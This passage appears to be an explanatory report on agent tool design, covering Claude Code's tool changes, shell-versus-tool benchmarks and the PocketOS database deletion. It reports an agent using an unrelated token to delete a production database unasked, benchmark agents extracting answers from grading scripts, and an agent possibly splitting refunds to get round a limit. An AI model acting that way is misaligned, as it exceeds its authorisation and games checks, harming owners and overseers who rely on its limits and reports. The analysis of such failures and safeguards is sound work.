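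After complaints, Anthropic made waiting the default again within days. Shihipar, who had made the change, apologized and said it should have been optional from the start. Before the change, users had reported that questions were holding up long jobs, and colleagues who tried the timer had liked it. Shihipar had not really meant the tool as a safety gate, but acknowledged that some users had come to treat it as one.

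A tool that asks a person for input needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. At Stripe, an unanswered refund request expires, and no money moves. For a few days in July, Claude Code carried on if the user didn't answer a question. Questions now stay open until the user answers, unless the user chooses a timeout of one, five or ten minutes. Customers can also install hooks, which are scripts that run before or after a tool call. Since November, in cloud sessions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, a hook that runs after the call can no longer replace the user's answer before Claude reads it, according to Anthropic (2026).

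### Tools that newer models outgrew

When Claude Code first came out, Claude tended to lose track of long tasks. The team gave it a to-do list tool to write down the steps, check them off and show them to the user. Claude still forgot steps, so the program inserted a reminder every five turns. The software company MinusX logged its own early use of Claude Code and found that only the tools for editing and reading files ran more often than the to-do list tool.

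Later models needed less help, and the reminders began to hinder them. Claude treated the reminders as instructions to stick to the list, even when it realized midway that it should change course. Claude Opus 4.5 was also much better at using subagents, which are additional agents that each do part of a job, but a simple checklist gave them no good way to coordinate. The team replaced the list with task management tools that record which tasks depend on others, pass updates between agents and let the model change or delete tasks.

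By December 2026, Anthropic had turned off the replacement task tools by default in ordinary sessions for models newer than Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says that newer models keep track of a long job without a written checklist, and that the tools' definitions and reminders take up context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. But users could also see from the list what Claude planned to do next, and those who want that now have to turn the tools back on.

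Search has changed even more. In the version that Anthropic first used internally, a program indexed the user's code in advance, retrieved passages that seemed relevant and gave them to Claude before each response. This was fast, but the index needed setup and could break on some machines, and Claude was limited to the passages the program picked. The team then gave Claude a tool called Grep, which searches files for a pattern, so that Claude could find context itself. Shihipar writes that Claude could hardly do this at first, but within about a year it could follow references through several layers of files.

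In April 2026 the team removed Grep as well on Mac and Linux, along with Glob, a tool that finds files by name. Claude now searches by running commands through Bash, which Anthropic says is faster because it avoids a separate tool call. The change makes review harder, because a Grep call can only search, while a search through Bash is a line of shell text that the program has to recognize as harmless before letting it run without a prompt. Rules and hooks that customers wrote for Grep no longer apply to these searches, which now count as Bash calls. If a customer removes Bash from a session, Grep and Glob come back.

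The team kept its file-editing tool after retiring Grep, mainly because people review the editing tool's calls. Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, told Willison that a call to this tool is a certain sign that a file is about to change, so the program can display the change and ask the user to approve it. New users like this. Wu thought the team could probably remove the tool without harm for people who let a second model handle approvals. Users don't see every change this way, however, because Claude can also alter a file with a shell command, and then they see the command instead of the edited lines.

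Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) concludes from this kind of experience that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and that those assumptions go out of date. Vercel, a web-hosting company, came to a similar view when it replaced most of a data-query agent's specialized tools with file access and shell commands.

But a newer model can be worse at using a particular tool. In a separate post, Willison (2026) relays a report from a developer working on Pi, another coding agent, that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields to calls to Pi's editing tool. Older Claude models had not done this. The edits were usually right, but Pi rejected the calls because they didn't match the schema. This may be partly because Anthropic trains its models on its own tool schemas. A business that upgrades its model should test all its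 tools again, including those it hasn't changed.

The history of Claude Code is weaker evidence about why the tools stopped helping. Anthropic changed its models and its tools over the same period, and it has published no trial comparing the same model with and without the to-do list, or with indexed search and with the model doing its own searching. The designers' observations, based on reading a great many transcripts, are good evidence that a tool can become a hindrance, but they don't show how much the agent improved when the team removed it.

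### A high bar for new tools

In April 2026, Claude Code had about 20 tools, and the team regularly asked whether it needed them all. Shihipar says the bar for adding a tool is high because each one gives the model another option to consider. Wu adds that each tool should have a distinct function so that Claude can easily tell which to call.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports how many tokens a large tool catalog can use. Five common MCP servers offer a total of 58 tools, and their definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work. The most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in the wrong arguments, especially when two tools have similar names, such as one that notifies a user and one that notifies a channel.

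The Claude Code team often tries to add an ability without adding a tool. For example, Claude couldn't answer questions about Claude Code itself. Users rarely asked these questions, so putting the answers in the system prompt, the instructions Claude receives in every session, would have added clutter that most sessions didn't need. The team instead gave Claude a link to the documentation, but Claude loaded long passages to find a one-sentence answer. The team eventually built a subagent that searches the documentation in its own context and returns only the answer. Claude still sometimes gets confused when users ask how to set it up.

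Anthropic's *Tools reference* now lists more than 20 tools, some available only on certain platforms or plans. The number matters less for security than it might seem. When the team removed Grep and Glob, the list got shorter, but Claude could still do just as much. A business that wants to know what an agent might do should check for a tool like Bash before counting the others.

### Writing tools with the model that will use them

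Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes a way to design tools that relies less on intuition. It starts with a prototype, which Claude Code can write if given the documentation for the software the tool will use. The developers then connect the prototype to an agent and try it themselves.

Next they write dozens of realistic tasks with answers that a program or another model can check. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer reports three charges for one purchase, and the agent has to find all the relevant log entries and work out whether other customers had the same problem. A weaker task would tell the agent to search the payment log for that customer's number, which tests very little because the agent doesn't have to work out where to look or what to search for.

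The developers run an agent on each task and record its accuracy, running time, tool calls, tokens and errors. They also ask the agent to write down its reasoning and comments on the tools. Anthropic warns that what agents leave out can matter more than what they include, so someone should read the full transcripts. When Anthropic launched a web search tool, it noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its searches, which made the results worse, and fixed this by improving the tool's description.

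The developers then paste the transcripts into Claude Code, which revises the tools. They test the new versions on tasks held out from the revision, to check that the tools haven't just been fitted to the examples. Amazon's pipeline had a similar loop of tests and repairs, but it tested whether each tool returned the right verdict. Anthropic tests whether an agent finishes its task, so a badly worded tool description counts as a fault even if the code is correct.

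Anthropic reports that Claude's revisions of the company's internal Slack and Asana tools did better on held-out tasks than versions its researchers had written by hand. The company gives more precise figures for three features it added to its developer platform. The first, tool search, lets the model look up tools when it needs them instead of reading every definition first. The second provides sample calls that illustrate conventions a schema can't express, such as a company's date format. The third lets the model write a script that calls several tools.

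| Feature | What Anthropic measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool search, Claude Opus 4 | Accuracy with a large tool library | 49% | 74% |
| Tool search, Claude Opus 4.5 | Accuracy with a large tool library | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| Sample calls | Accuracy on complex arguments | 72% | 90% |
| Calling tools from a script | Average tokens on complex research tasks | 43,588 | 27,297 |
| Calling tools from a script | Accuracy on internal knowledge retrieval | 25.6% | 28.5% |

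These are comparisons with and without a feature, unlike the history of the to-do list. Still, Anthropic ran them on its own products and doesn't give the number of tasks. The missing count matters most for the three-point difference in the last row, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks but probably not with several thousand. The gains from tool search and sample calls are large enough to be more convincing.

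Earlier test results may not hold for current models. Tool search raised Opus 4's score by 25 points but the stronger Opus 4.5's by fewer than nine. In July 2026, Shihipar told Willison that removing examples from Claude Code's system prompt had been extremely helpful with newer models, because Claude was more inventive than the examples. That prompt is now over 80% shorter for the most advanced models, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Sample calls in a tool definition serve a different purpose from examples in a prompt, so they may still be useful, but a developer would need to rerun the comparison to find out.

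### What the design advice means for a reviewer

Anthropic's advice aims to make tools easier for a model to use, but much of it helps people too. The company recommends starting the names of related tools with the same prefix, and calling an argument "user_id" instead of "user" to make clear what belongs there. It also found that Claude made fewer mistakes when tools returned readable names instead of long strings of letters and digits. Readable names also help a person approving a message, who can understand "Jane Smith" more easily than a 12-digit number. But a company may employ two people called Jane Smith, so the approval screen should show the number as well.

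Error messages should explain how to correct mistakes in a call, such as a misspelled date. This is riskier when the call exceeds a deliberate limit, such as the shop's cap on refunds, because the model may split the sum to get around it. The message could instead tell the model to pass larger refunds to a manager.

To save context, tools should filter or shorten long results and make clear that they have done so. Claude Code limits a tool's response to 25,000 tokens by default. When it cuts a file short, it adds a notice, and a partial reading doesn't meet the requirement that Claude read a file before editing it. The Grep tool's output was less clear until version 2.1.208. If the tool couldn't process Claude's search pattern, it reported that it had found no files, even when the text was there. An agent checking whether any code still used an old function could have concluded that the function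 was safe to delete.

Anthropic suggests replacing three tools, which list users, list events and create an event, with one that finds a free time and books the meeting. The model then makes one call and doesn't have to read everyone's calendar. But with three tools, a business could let the agent read calendars freely and have a person approve each booking. The merged tool needs permission to read and write every time it runs, and the person who approves the call may not know what time the code will choose.

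Another suggested tool returns a customer's details, transactions and notes in a single call. An agent that needs only an address also receives the transactions and any instructions an attacker has hidden in the notes.

Merging steps can also make a tool narrower. When the shop's refund tool looks up the price itself, the model has fewer decisions to make. The reviewer has more code to read, but only once. Stripe's broad tool combines alternative operations instead of steps, so the model still picks one on each call.

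Calling tools from a script takes merging further, because the model decides which steps to combine while it works. In Anthropic's example, a manager asks which of 20 employees have overspent their travel budgets. Claude writes a script that fetches more than 2,000 expense items, adds them up and returns only the names of the two or three who overspent. Each request still goes through the developer's program, so limits in the tools' own code still apply. But a reviewer has to read a script Claude has just written to know how many calls there will be and in what order. Amazon built its 44 tools to avoid this kind of code.

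Developers choose which tools a script may call, and Anthropic recommends the ones that are safe to run twice. A tool that reads expenses is safe to repeat, but the shop's refund tool is not, because a script that retried after a slow reply could refund the same kettle twice.

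## What a fixed set of tools costs: Microsoft's comparison with a shell

The Claude Code team dropped its search tools because Claude could search through Bash, but it published no comparison of the two. In September 2026, Mak, Suresh and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, ran a broader comparison that covered office work as well as software. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, they gave the same models typed tools, a shell or a mixture. Agents with only a shell did better than agents with only typed tools, by a wide margin on one set of tasks and a small margin on the other.

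### Five interfaces for the same models

The researchers used two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and two sets of tasks. One set, TheAgentCompany, has 174 tasks in a simulated software company. The agent works with a chat program, a file store, a code host and a project tracker. It can also message coworkers, and another model writes their replies. In one task, the agent checks résumés in the file store against hiring requirements in the chat.

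APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent uses a shared folder of files to answer questions, or creates and edits documents in it. In one example from Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the agent models what shareholders would receive if their company converted to a real estate investment trust.

Each model attempted every task through five interfaces.

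- Typed tools only: the agent calls tools from a fixed catalog, one call at a time. The catalog has 60 tools for TheAgentCompany and 20 for APEX-Agents.
- Typed tools and a shell: the agent has the same catalog and can also run commands.
- Shell only: the agent has no catalog and does everything through commands.
- Shell and saved tools: the agent has a shell and a folder that persists from one task to the next. Its instructions encourage it to write reusable tools, keep them there and call them in later tasks.
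- Programs over the catalog: the model writes a Python program that can call the typed tools, repeat calls and pass results from one to another. The program has no shell and no other way to act. Anthropic and OpenAI sell this as programmatic tool calling, and Anthropic's travel-budget script was an example of it.

Scores include partial credit. Programs check TheAgentCompany's tasks at a series of milestones, and a model grades APEX-Agents results against a list of criteria. The table gives average scores, with average tokens per task in brackets.

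| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9% (945,000) | 45.3% (465,000) | 41.1% (397,000) | 39.8% (328,000) |
| Typed tools and shell | 67.2% (569,000) | 66.3% (508,000) | 47.2% (396,000) | 45.5% (257,000) |
| Shell only | 69.4% (264,000) | 67.1% (377,000) | 48.5% (215,000) | 44.6% (176,000) |
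| Shell and saved tools | 67.1% (249,000) | 66.4% (436,000) | 46.9% (237,000) | 45.9% (228,000) |
| Programs over the catalog | 52.9% (406,000) | 45.1% (242,000) | 40.1% (337,000) | 37.8% (256,000) |

On TheAgentCompany, the shell alone beat typed tools by 24.5 points for Opus 4.8 and 21.8 for GPT-5.5. On APEX-Agents, the gaps were 7.4 and 4.8 points. The shell agents used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. For Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, switching to the shell cut the estimated cost of a task from $1.20 to $0.37 and raised the share of tasks solved completely from 24.1% to 50.6%.

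The researchers also compared the interfaces task by task, counting each model's attempt separately. The shell did better than typed tools on 161 of TheAgentCompany's tasks and worse on only 15, with 172 ties. On APEX-Agents it did better on 220 and worse on 144, with 596 ties. Some of those 144 losses are probably due to chance, since a model may do better or worse on a second attempt. Still, switching to a shell is much less certain to help with work on documents than with work across several applications.

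Adding the typed catalog to the shell made no detectable difference to the scores, and it cost more tokens in all four cases.

### Why the shell did better

A shell lets the model combine many steps in one call. Suppose an agent has to copy 30 issues from the project tracker to the code host. With typed tools, it creates each issue with a separate call. Each result stays in the conversation, which the model rereads before its next call. If every call adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 30,000, for a total of 465,000. With a shell, the model can write a loop that copies all 30 issues and prints one line at the end.

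The measurements are consistent with this. With typed tools, Opus 4.8 used an average of 945,000 tokens per TheAgentCompany task, of which 855,000 were text it had already read in an earlier turn. The shell agents made almost as many calls, a median of 12.8 per task compared with 14.0 for the agents with typed tools. But a typical shell call contained four commands, and the calls and their results took up less than half as much text.

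On APEX-Agents, the model used the shell mainly to process files. The typical call contained a 12-line program, and about two-thirds of calls had a loop or a condition. As with the travel-budget script, the model then reads only the figures it needs instead of whole spreadsheets.

On TheAgentCompany, 16.2% of calls by agents with only typed tools exactly repeated an earlier call in the same task, compared with 0.3% for agents with a shell. Mak and colleagues point out that a single shell command can repeat work inside a loop, which the count misses. The low figure therefore shows that the model made fewer repeated calls, but not necessarily that less work was repeated.

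These explanations account for the savings in tokens better than for the higher scores. Like the shell, a program that calls the catalog's tools can combine steps, filter results and repeat calls. Using one cut Opus 4.8's token use on TheAgentCompany from 945,000 to 406,000. But averaged over both models, it raised the score on that benchmark by only 3.5 points over direct tool calls, while the shell raised it by 24.6. On APEX-Agents, the program scored 1.5 points lower than direct calls, a difference that could be due to chance.

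Part of the remaining gap may exist because companies train their models heavily on Bash. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2% of the calls that ran programs over the catalog succeeded, compared with 92.1% of shell calls. The other likely cause is that the shell could do things the catalog couldn't. None of the 60 tools for TheAgentCompany runs a program, so an agent with only those tools can edit code but can't test its changes. The gap between interfaces was widest in software engineering and narrowest in corporate law, as one would expect if missing tools caused much of it.

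### Missing tools and narrow arguments

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, a study by the business software company ServiceNow, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation more directly. They gave four models 729 tasks on three business platforms. The models completed between 33% and 39% of the tasks with typed tools from publicly available MCP servers, and between 73% and 79% with a shell.

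The number of tools mattered less than what they covered. The MCP server for ServiceNow's own platform offered 83 tools, and agents using it completed at most 18.5% of the tasks there. The server for ERPNext, a platform for accounts and inventory, had only seven tools, but they could create, read, change or delete any type of record. Agents using them completed more than half of the tasks, whichever model they ran on.

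In one ServiceNow task, the agent had to order an iPad Pro. The agent with a fixed set of tools could find the product but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed the task. An agent with a shell got several requests wrong, then found the right address and placed the order.

Even on tasks that the tools could in principle handle, the typed agents did worse, because the tools' arguments left out fields and search options that the tasks needed. A single general tool that could send any request to the platform closed nearly the whole gap, so the agents needed flexible access more than they needed a shell. Such a tool is typed but not narrow, since one call can do almost anything the credential permits. Narrowness makes a tool safe to approve in advance, but it also took away most of these agents' performance.

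A developer can try to fill the gaps with more narrow tools. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this could achieve on 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Their agents had to make every change through a fixed set of commands for each application. The best agent completed 48.2% of the tasks, and the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the graders' individual checks. After the researchers had a model add missing commands and fix faulty ones, the same agent completed 69.3% of the tasks.

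That model could read the graders' code, which showed exactly which commands the tasks required. A business designing a catalog has to guess what its users will ask for, so 69.3% is best read as an upper limit. Some scores fell with more commands, from 64.1% to 56.4% for word-processor documents and from 47.2% to 41.7% for spreadsheets.

Commands have no consistent advantage over typed tools when both offer exactly the same operations. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) gave six models identical actions, either as typed tools or as text commands, and used the same program to carry out both. On simulated household chores, Qwen3 14B, a small open-weight model, scored 20.1 with typed tools and 56.7 with commands. On simulated shopping, typed tools scored higher, 64.4 to 59.5. Most of the models were small, so the sizes of these differences may not carry over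 to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. A business choosing between them would have to test its own model on its own tasks.

### Tools the agents wrote for themselves

In Mak and colleagues' experiment, the agents that could save tools wrote 75 and reused 42 in later tasks. GPT-5.5 reused all ten of its tools on APEX-Agents, while Opus 4.8 reused 14 of its 32. The most used tool was a script for extracting text from documents, which agents used in 254 of the 960 attempts. Many of the others duplicated functions already in the typed catalog, such as reading chat messages.

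Agents with saved tools did not score detectably better than agents with only a shell. Their average score was 1.6 points lower on TheAgentCompany and 0.2 points lower on APEX-Agents, and both differences could be due to chance. On the APEX-Agents tasks where they called saved tools, they also used 63,000 more tokens on average than agents with only a shell. GPT-5.5's calls to its saved tools failed more often than the new commands it wrote. On APEX-Agents, this was mostly because it passed arguments that the tools rejected.

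This result doesn't necessarily contradict the gains Amazon got from its compiled tools, because Amazon tested its tools before using them and its agent repeats the same steps thousands of times. Mak and colleagues' agents met a new task each time, and the researchers describe no tests or human review of what the agents saved. Their result is therefore evidence about unreviewed tools for varied work, and only weak evidence about whether a reviewed library would help on a routine job.

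It may also matter that the same model wrote and used the tools. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) had five models do tasks on websites with tools that other models had written. Tools by GPT-5 mini raised the weaker GPT-5 nano's score from 24.4% to 28.6%, but lowered the stronger GPT-5's from 52.9% to 50.9%. A strong model that writes tools for a weaker one passes on some of its ability, but a model that writes tools for itself can often produce the same code again when it needs it. Tools based on interfaces that people had built for the websites covered a broad range of what each site could do, and they raised all five models' scores by at least 12 points.

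Agents may get more from saving what they learn about an unfamiliar system. Bechard and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep notes and scripts as it worked through its tasks. Most of the files were recipes with warnings, such as which field name the system required. Completion rose by 3.4 points on ServiceNow's platform and 5.3 on ERPNext, and the cost per task on ServiceNow's platform fell by 43.7%. The notes barely helped on the code host GitLab, which was already very familiar to the model. Bechard and colleagues ran each platform's tasks only once, in one order, so the cost saving is more convincing than the small gains in completion.

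### What the scores leave out

The case for a shell is weaker than it looks from the largest gap alone. That gap comes from TheAgentCompany, which had no typed catalog, so Mak and colleagues built one. Better tools might have narrowed the gap. On APEX-Agents, where they used the benchmark's existing tools, the gap was less than a third as large. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the question, because its Copilot Studio product runs agents through a shell.

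The shell was tested in safer conditions than many businesses have. TheAgentCompany is a simulation with no real customers. On APEX-Agents, the shell could reach only certain files, and the researchers removed the environment settings where programs often keep passwords. An agent that deleted the wrong folder could spoil its score, but nobody lost any data.

The scores measured whether agents finished their tasks, not how much harm a mistake could do or how long a person would need to review the agent's actions. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own tests, which checked that the requested change existed but not that everything else had stayed the same. They audited the requests separately and found that unintended changes were rare.

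During development, Mak and colleagues saw agents with a shell take shortcuts on TheAgentCompany. Some found the grading scripts in the benchmark's public code and extracted the answers. Others read the files that controlled the simulated coworkers, so they didn't need to ask them anything. Both would have counted as successes under a simple score. Before the final runs, the researchers blocked access to the public code and encrypted the coworkers' files. They had to think of each shortcut separately, whereas someone writing a catalog starts with nothing permitted and adds what the job needs.

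Mak and colleagues favor a shell where an organization can isolate the agent's commands, and programs that call tools from a catalog where security or compliance rules limit the agent to approved actions. They suggest that businesses test the interfaces on their own work, keeping permissions and human review constant, and measure how much correction the results need.

Isolating the shell isn't enough if the agent holds a credential with broad access. In a sample of the ServiceNow runs, 97.3% of the shell agent's calls used curl, a command for sending web requests. A list of approved commands would have to include curl, which could then reach everything the credential allowed. Bechard and colleagues therefore regard the credential as the real point of control.

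### Control by screen, mouse and keyboard

An agent can also have broad access without a shell by using the same graphical interface as a person. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested how much typed tools add to this kind of control in *OSWorld-MCP*. Their agents worked on 361 desktop tasks with 11 basic operations, such as clicking, dragging, scrolling and typing. In a second condition, they could also call typed tools.

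OpenAI's o3 model wrote 72 candidate tools from code that had solved a task, and another 192 came from existing MCP servers. The researchers kept a tool only if at least two experienced reviewers accepted it. The reviewers removed duplicates and tools that suited only a single task, which left 158 tools for seven applications.

All six models tested did better with tools when they had up to 50 steps per task, and those that did worst by screen alone mostly gained the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 13.3% to 27.2%, and o3 from 12.8% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the six by screen alone, rose only from 40.1% to 43.3%.

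The agents normally saw only the tools relevant to the application they were using. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its score in a shorter test fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

*ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the same tools lowered the scores of five of six models on these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 61.9% to 48.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4, which had gained from tools in 2025, fell from 47.7% to 43.5%. The two studies set up their agents differently, and the later one left out impossible tasks, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the losses to agents switching badly between tools and the screen. The only model that improved was their own, which they had trained to choose between the two.

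Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, then tested two versions of one small model. Tools raised the score by 4.0 points for the version that reasons in writing before it acts, and lowered it by 5.9 points for the version that doesn't. Both versions left most of the available tools unused.

In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (November 2026) built software for four jobs: finding a destination in a simulated building, finding one with a guide's help, marking parts of a 3D scan and marking objects in a video. An agent controlled the software either by screen, mouse and keyboard or through text commands with the same functions, and could not choose between them. The two scores were within four points of each other on every job, and the screen scored higher on two of the four.

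This is good evidence that clicking itself need not reduce accuracy much. It is weaker evidence about office software, because the researchers built the screens themselves and gave both interfaces the same functions. In 2025, tools helped partly because models were bad at clicking, and that advantage has shrunk. Tools and screens still differ in coverage, and that difference can favor either one. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 48.2% for the original commands and 69.3% for the repaired ones.

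Results also depend on the task. Every agent using commands failed to create a label track in the audio editor Audacity, where the available commands didn't reliably save one, but every screen agent succeeded. On a four-page diagram the results were reversed, because the screen agents ran out of steps before drawing all the shapes. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that all three command-line agents beat all three screen agents on 45 phone tasks, but the study used tasks selected as suitable for commands.

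Using the screen is also usually more expensive. Fan and colleagues put one screenshot at about 2,000 tokens, and a long task can need dozens. On ERPNext, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 81.6% of Bechard and colleagues' tasks through a browser and 76.8% through a shell, but the browser cost $6.49 per task and the shell $0.72.

### What only the screen reaches

Of the 309 desktop tasks that Fan and colleagues used, 79 couldn't be done with the available tools. Three of the applications had no tools. Others had tools, but not for tasks such as recoloring a slide or working through a complicated web page. An agent that couldn't use the screen would fail all 79, however well it used the tools.

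Business platforms have similar gaps. An administrator on ServiceNow's platform can temporarily act as another user, for example to see what that person sees. Bechard and colleagues' shell agent sent a request to what looked like the right address and received a success reply, but nothing had changed, because the feature depends on information stored in the browser. The browser agent switched users in two clicks. The platform also has a drag-and-drop editor for building automatic workflows, which has no equivalent in its public programming interface.

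Giving an agent both interfaces helps if the model chooses well between them. On the 330 ServiceNow tasks, the shell agent solved 55 that the browser agent couldn't, and the browser agent solved 51 that the shell agent couldn't. With both, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 83.0%, compared with 79.1% for the shell alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing, and its cost rose about fourfold, mostly because it used the browser for jobs it could have done with a single request. Bechard and colleagues suggest starting with the shell and opening the browser only for the kinds of task that need it. A business that prefers narrow tools could also reserve the browser for such tasks, so that a person has to watch the screen only when the agent uses it.

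### Why a click is harder to check

A program can compare the amount in a typed refund call with a limit, but a click contains only a position. To apply the shop's 50-dollar limit to a click, the program would have to work out from the screenshot that the position is on the refund button, then find the amount, which the agent may have entered several steps earlier. The program can easily check that the click falls within the screen, but that doesn't show whether the refund is within the limit.

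Permissions for individual operations don't help much either. The 11 operations in *OSWorld-MCP* are the same whether the agent is changing a font or sending money. An agent can do very little without permission to click, but that permission lets it use every button its account can reach. The limits have to come from the account's permissions or from the application itself.

Approval can also go out of date in seconds because, as Fan and colleagues note, positions stop being valid when the interface changes. If a person approves a click on "Cancel" and a banner then loads and pushes everything down, the click may land on "Confirm". A request to refund order 4471 would still mean the same thing after the same change. Some agents also send several actions at once. Aggarwal and Welleck's agent could send up to 16 actions before it received another screenshot, so the screenshots would not show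 a reviewer what the screen looked like in between.

Bechard and colleagues' browser agent received a text outline of each page, the kind browsers prepare for blind users, with names for buttons and fields. These names can make clicks easier to review, because "click Refund" is easier to understand than a pair of coordinates. But a reviewer still can't tell from the name "Confirm" what a button will confirm. The same set of browser tools also let the agent run its own code on the page.

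The screen does help with checking, because it often shows the result. Fan and colleagues give the example of a find-and-replace tool that reports success after replacing nothing. A person looking at the document would see that the old words were still there. But the screen can also be misleading. Zhou and colleagues found agents that went through all the right menus and declared the job done without checking that the application had saved the file.

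## When a broader tool is within reach: the PocketOS deletion

Bechard and colleagues regarded the credential as the real point of control over an agent with a shell. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS found a credential that nobody had meant it to use and deleted the company's main database with it. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a hosting company.

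### From a credential mismatch to a deleted database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account the day after the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an article on X. On Friday, April 24, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

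The agent needed an access token for PocketOS's Railway account to delete a volume. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it in a shell command that called Railway's programming interface, or API, to delete a volume. That volume held the production database, which customers were using. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

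The volume's backups disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. The company restored that copy, which left rental businesses with no records from the three months since. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and staff couldn't look up their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

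Railway did recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement, dated Monday, April 27, while 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* dates it Sunday. A difference in time zones may explain this. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after the two got in touch. They can't be counting from Crane's first public message to Cooper, because that was sent within ten minutes of the deletion and PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days.

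Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway received the request, so it is well placed to report what the agent asked for and what the token allowed. The details about the staging task, the mismatch and the unrelated file depend on Crane's account.

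The two sides describe the backups differently. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that the company also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site. Neither makes clear which copy Railway restored.

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This explanation, which Crane and several news outlets called a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not it is true.

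Reports disagree about the date of the deletion, but Crane's account points to Friday, April 24. Crane wrote on Saturday that it had happened the previous afternoon, and described April 23 as the day before it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also give April 24. A news article in the database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as Friday, April 25, but April 25 was a Saturday. 6abc calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would make it Saturday.

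### A token for domains that could delete storage

The token gave access to everything in PocketOS's Railway account. Crane thought of it as narrow because of its purpose, but that purpose did not limit what the token could do. Crane says the company would never have stored the token if it had known this.

Crane blames Railway, saying it offered no scoped tokens, so every token could do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did have narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that the token in this case had the broadest scope available. But Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's screens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

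Both are partly right. The narrower tokens work only in certain places, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe any that allow only certain actions there, such as managing domains. The exception is a login system for outside applications, in which users grant specific permissions.

### Testing the safeguards against the facts

A narrower token might have stopped the deletion, depending on how Crane had narrowed it. If the token had worked only in staging, Railway should have refused to delete a production volume. But Crane needed it to manage domains for the company's services, which presumably included production, and a token limited to production could still have deleted the production database. Only a token that could change domains but not storage would clearly have prevented the deletion.

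Finer permissions don't always settle which token to issue. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. About 30% to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones had no single narrowest set of permissions. Several sets were each as narrow as the task permitted, but they allowed different operations that the task didn't need. Someone then has to decide which of those operations would do the least harm.

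PocketOS already had a separate environment, and the agent was working in it. This gave no protection because the agent could reach a token that worked in production. If the company had kept the token somewhere the agent couldn't read, the agent would have had to stop, ask for help or find another credential.

Delayed deletion is the safeguard that best suits this case. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so the same delay on the API would have left almost two days to undo the deletion. A delay works whatever the agent's reason for deleting the volume, even if nobody is watching at the time. It wouldn't help if an agent overwrote the records inside the database or sent them to a stranger.

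Action approval is harder to judge, because Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. A person shown this command would have seen the word "volumeDelete" and an ID of letters and digits, but nothing showing that the volume belonged to production. An attentive reviewer might still have asked why a credential mismatch called for deleting storage, but people who approve many commands don't always pay close attention.

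Crane wants hosting companies to ask for confirmation themselves, by text message, email or another method that an agent can't complete. Their request could be more informative than a prompt in the editor, because Railway can look up which volume the ID refers to and what uses it. Crane also suggests making the caller type the volume's name, but an agent could do that too.

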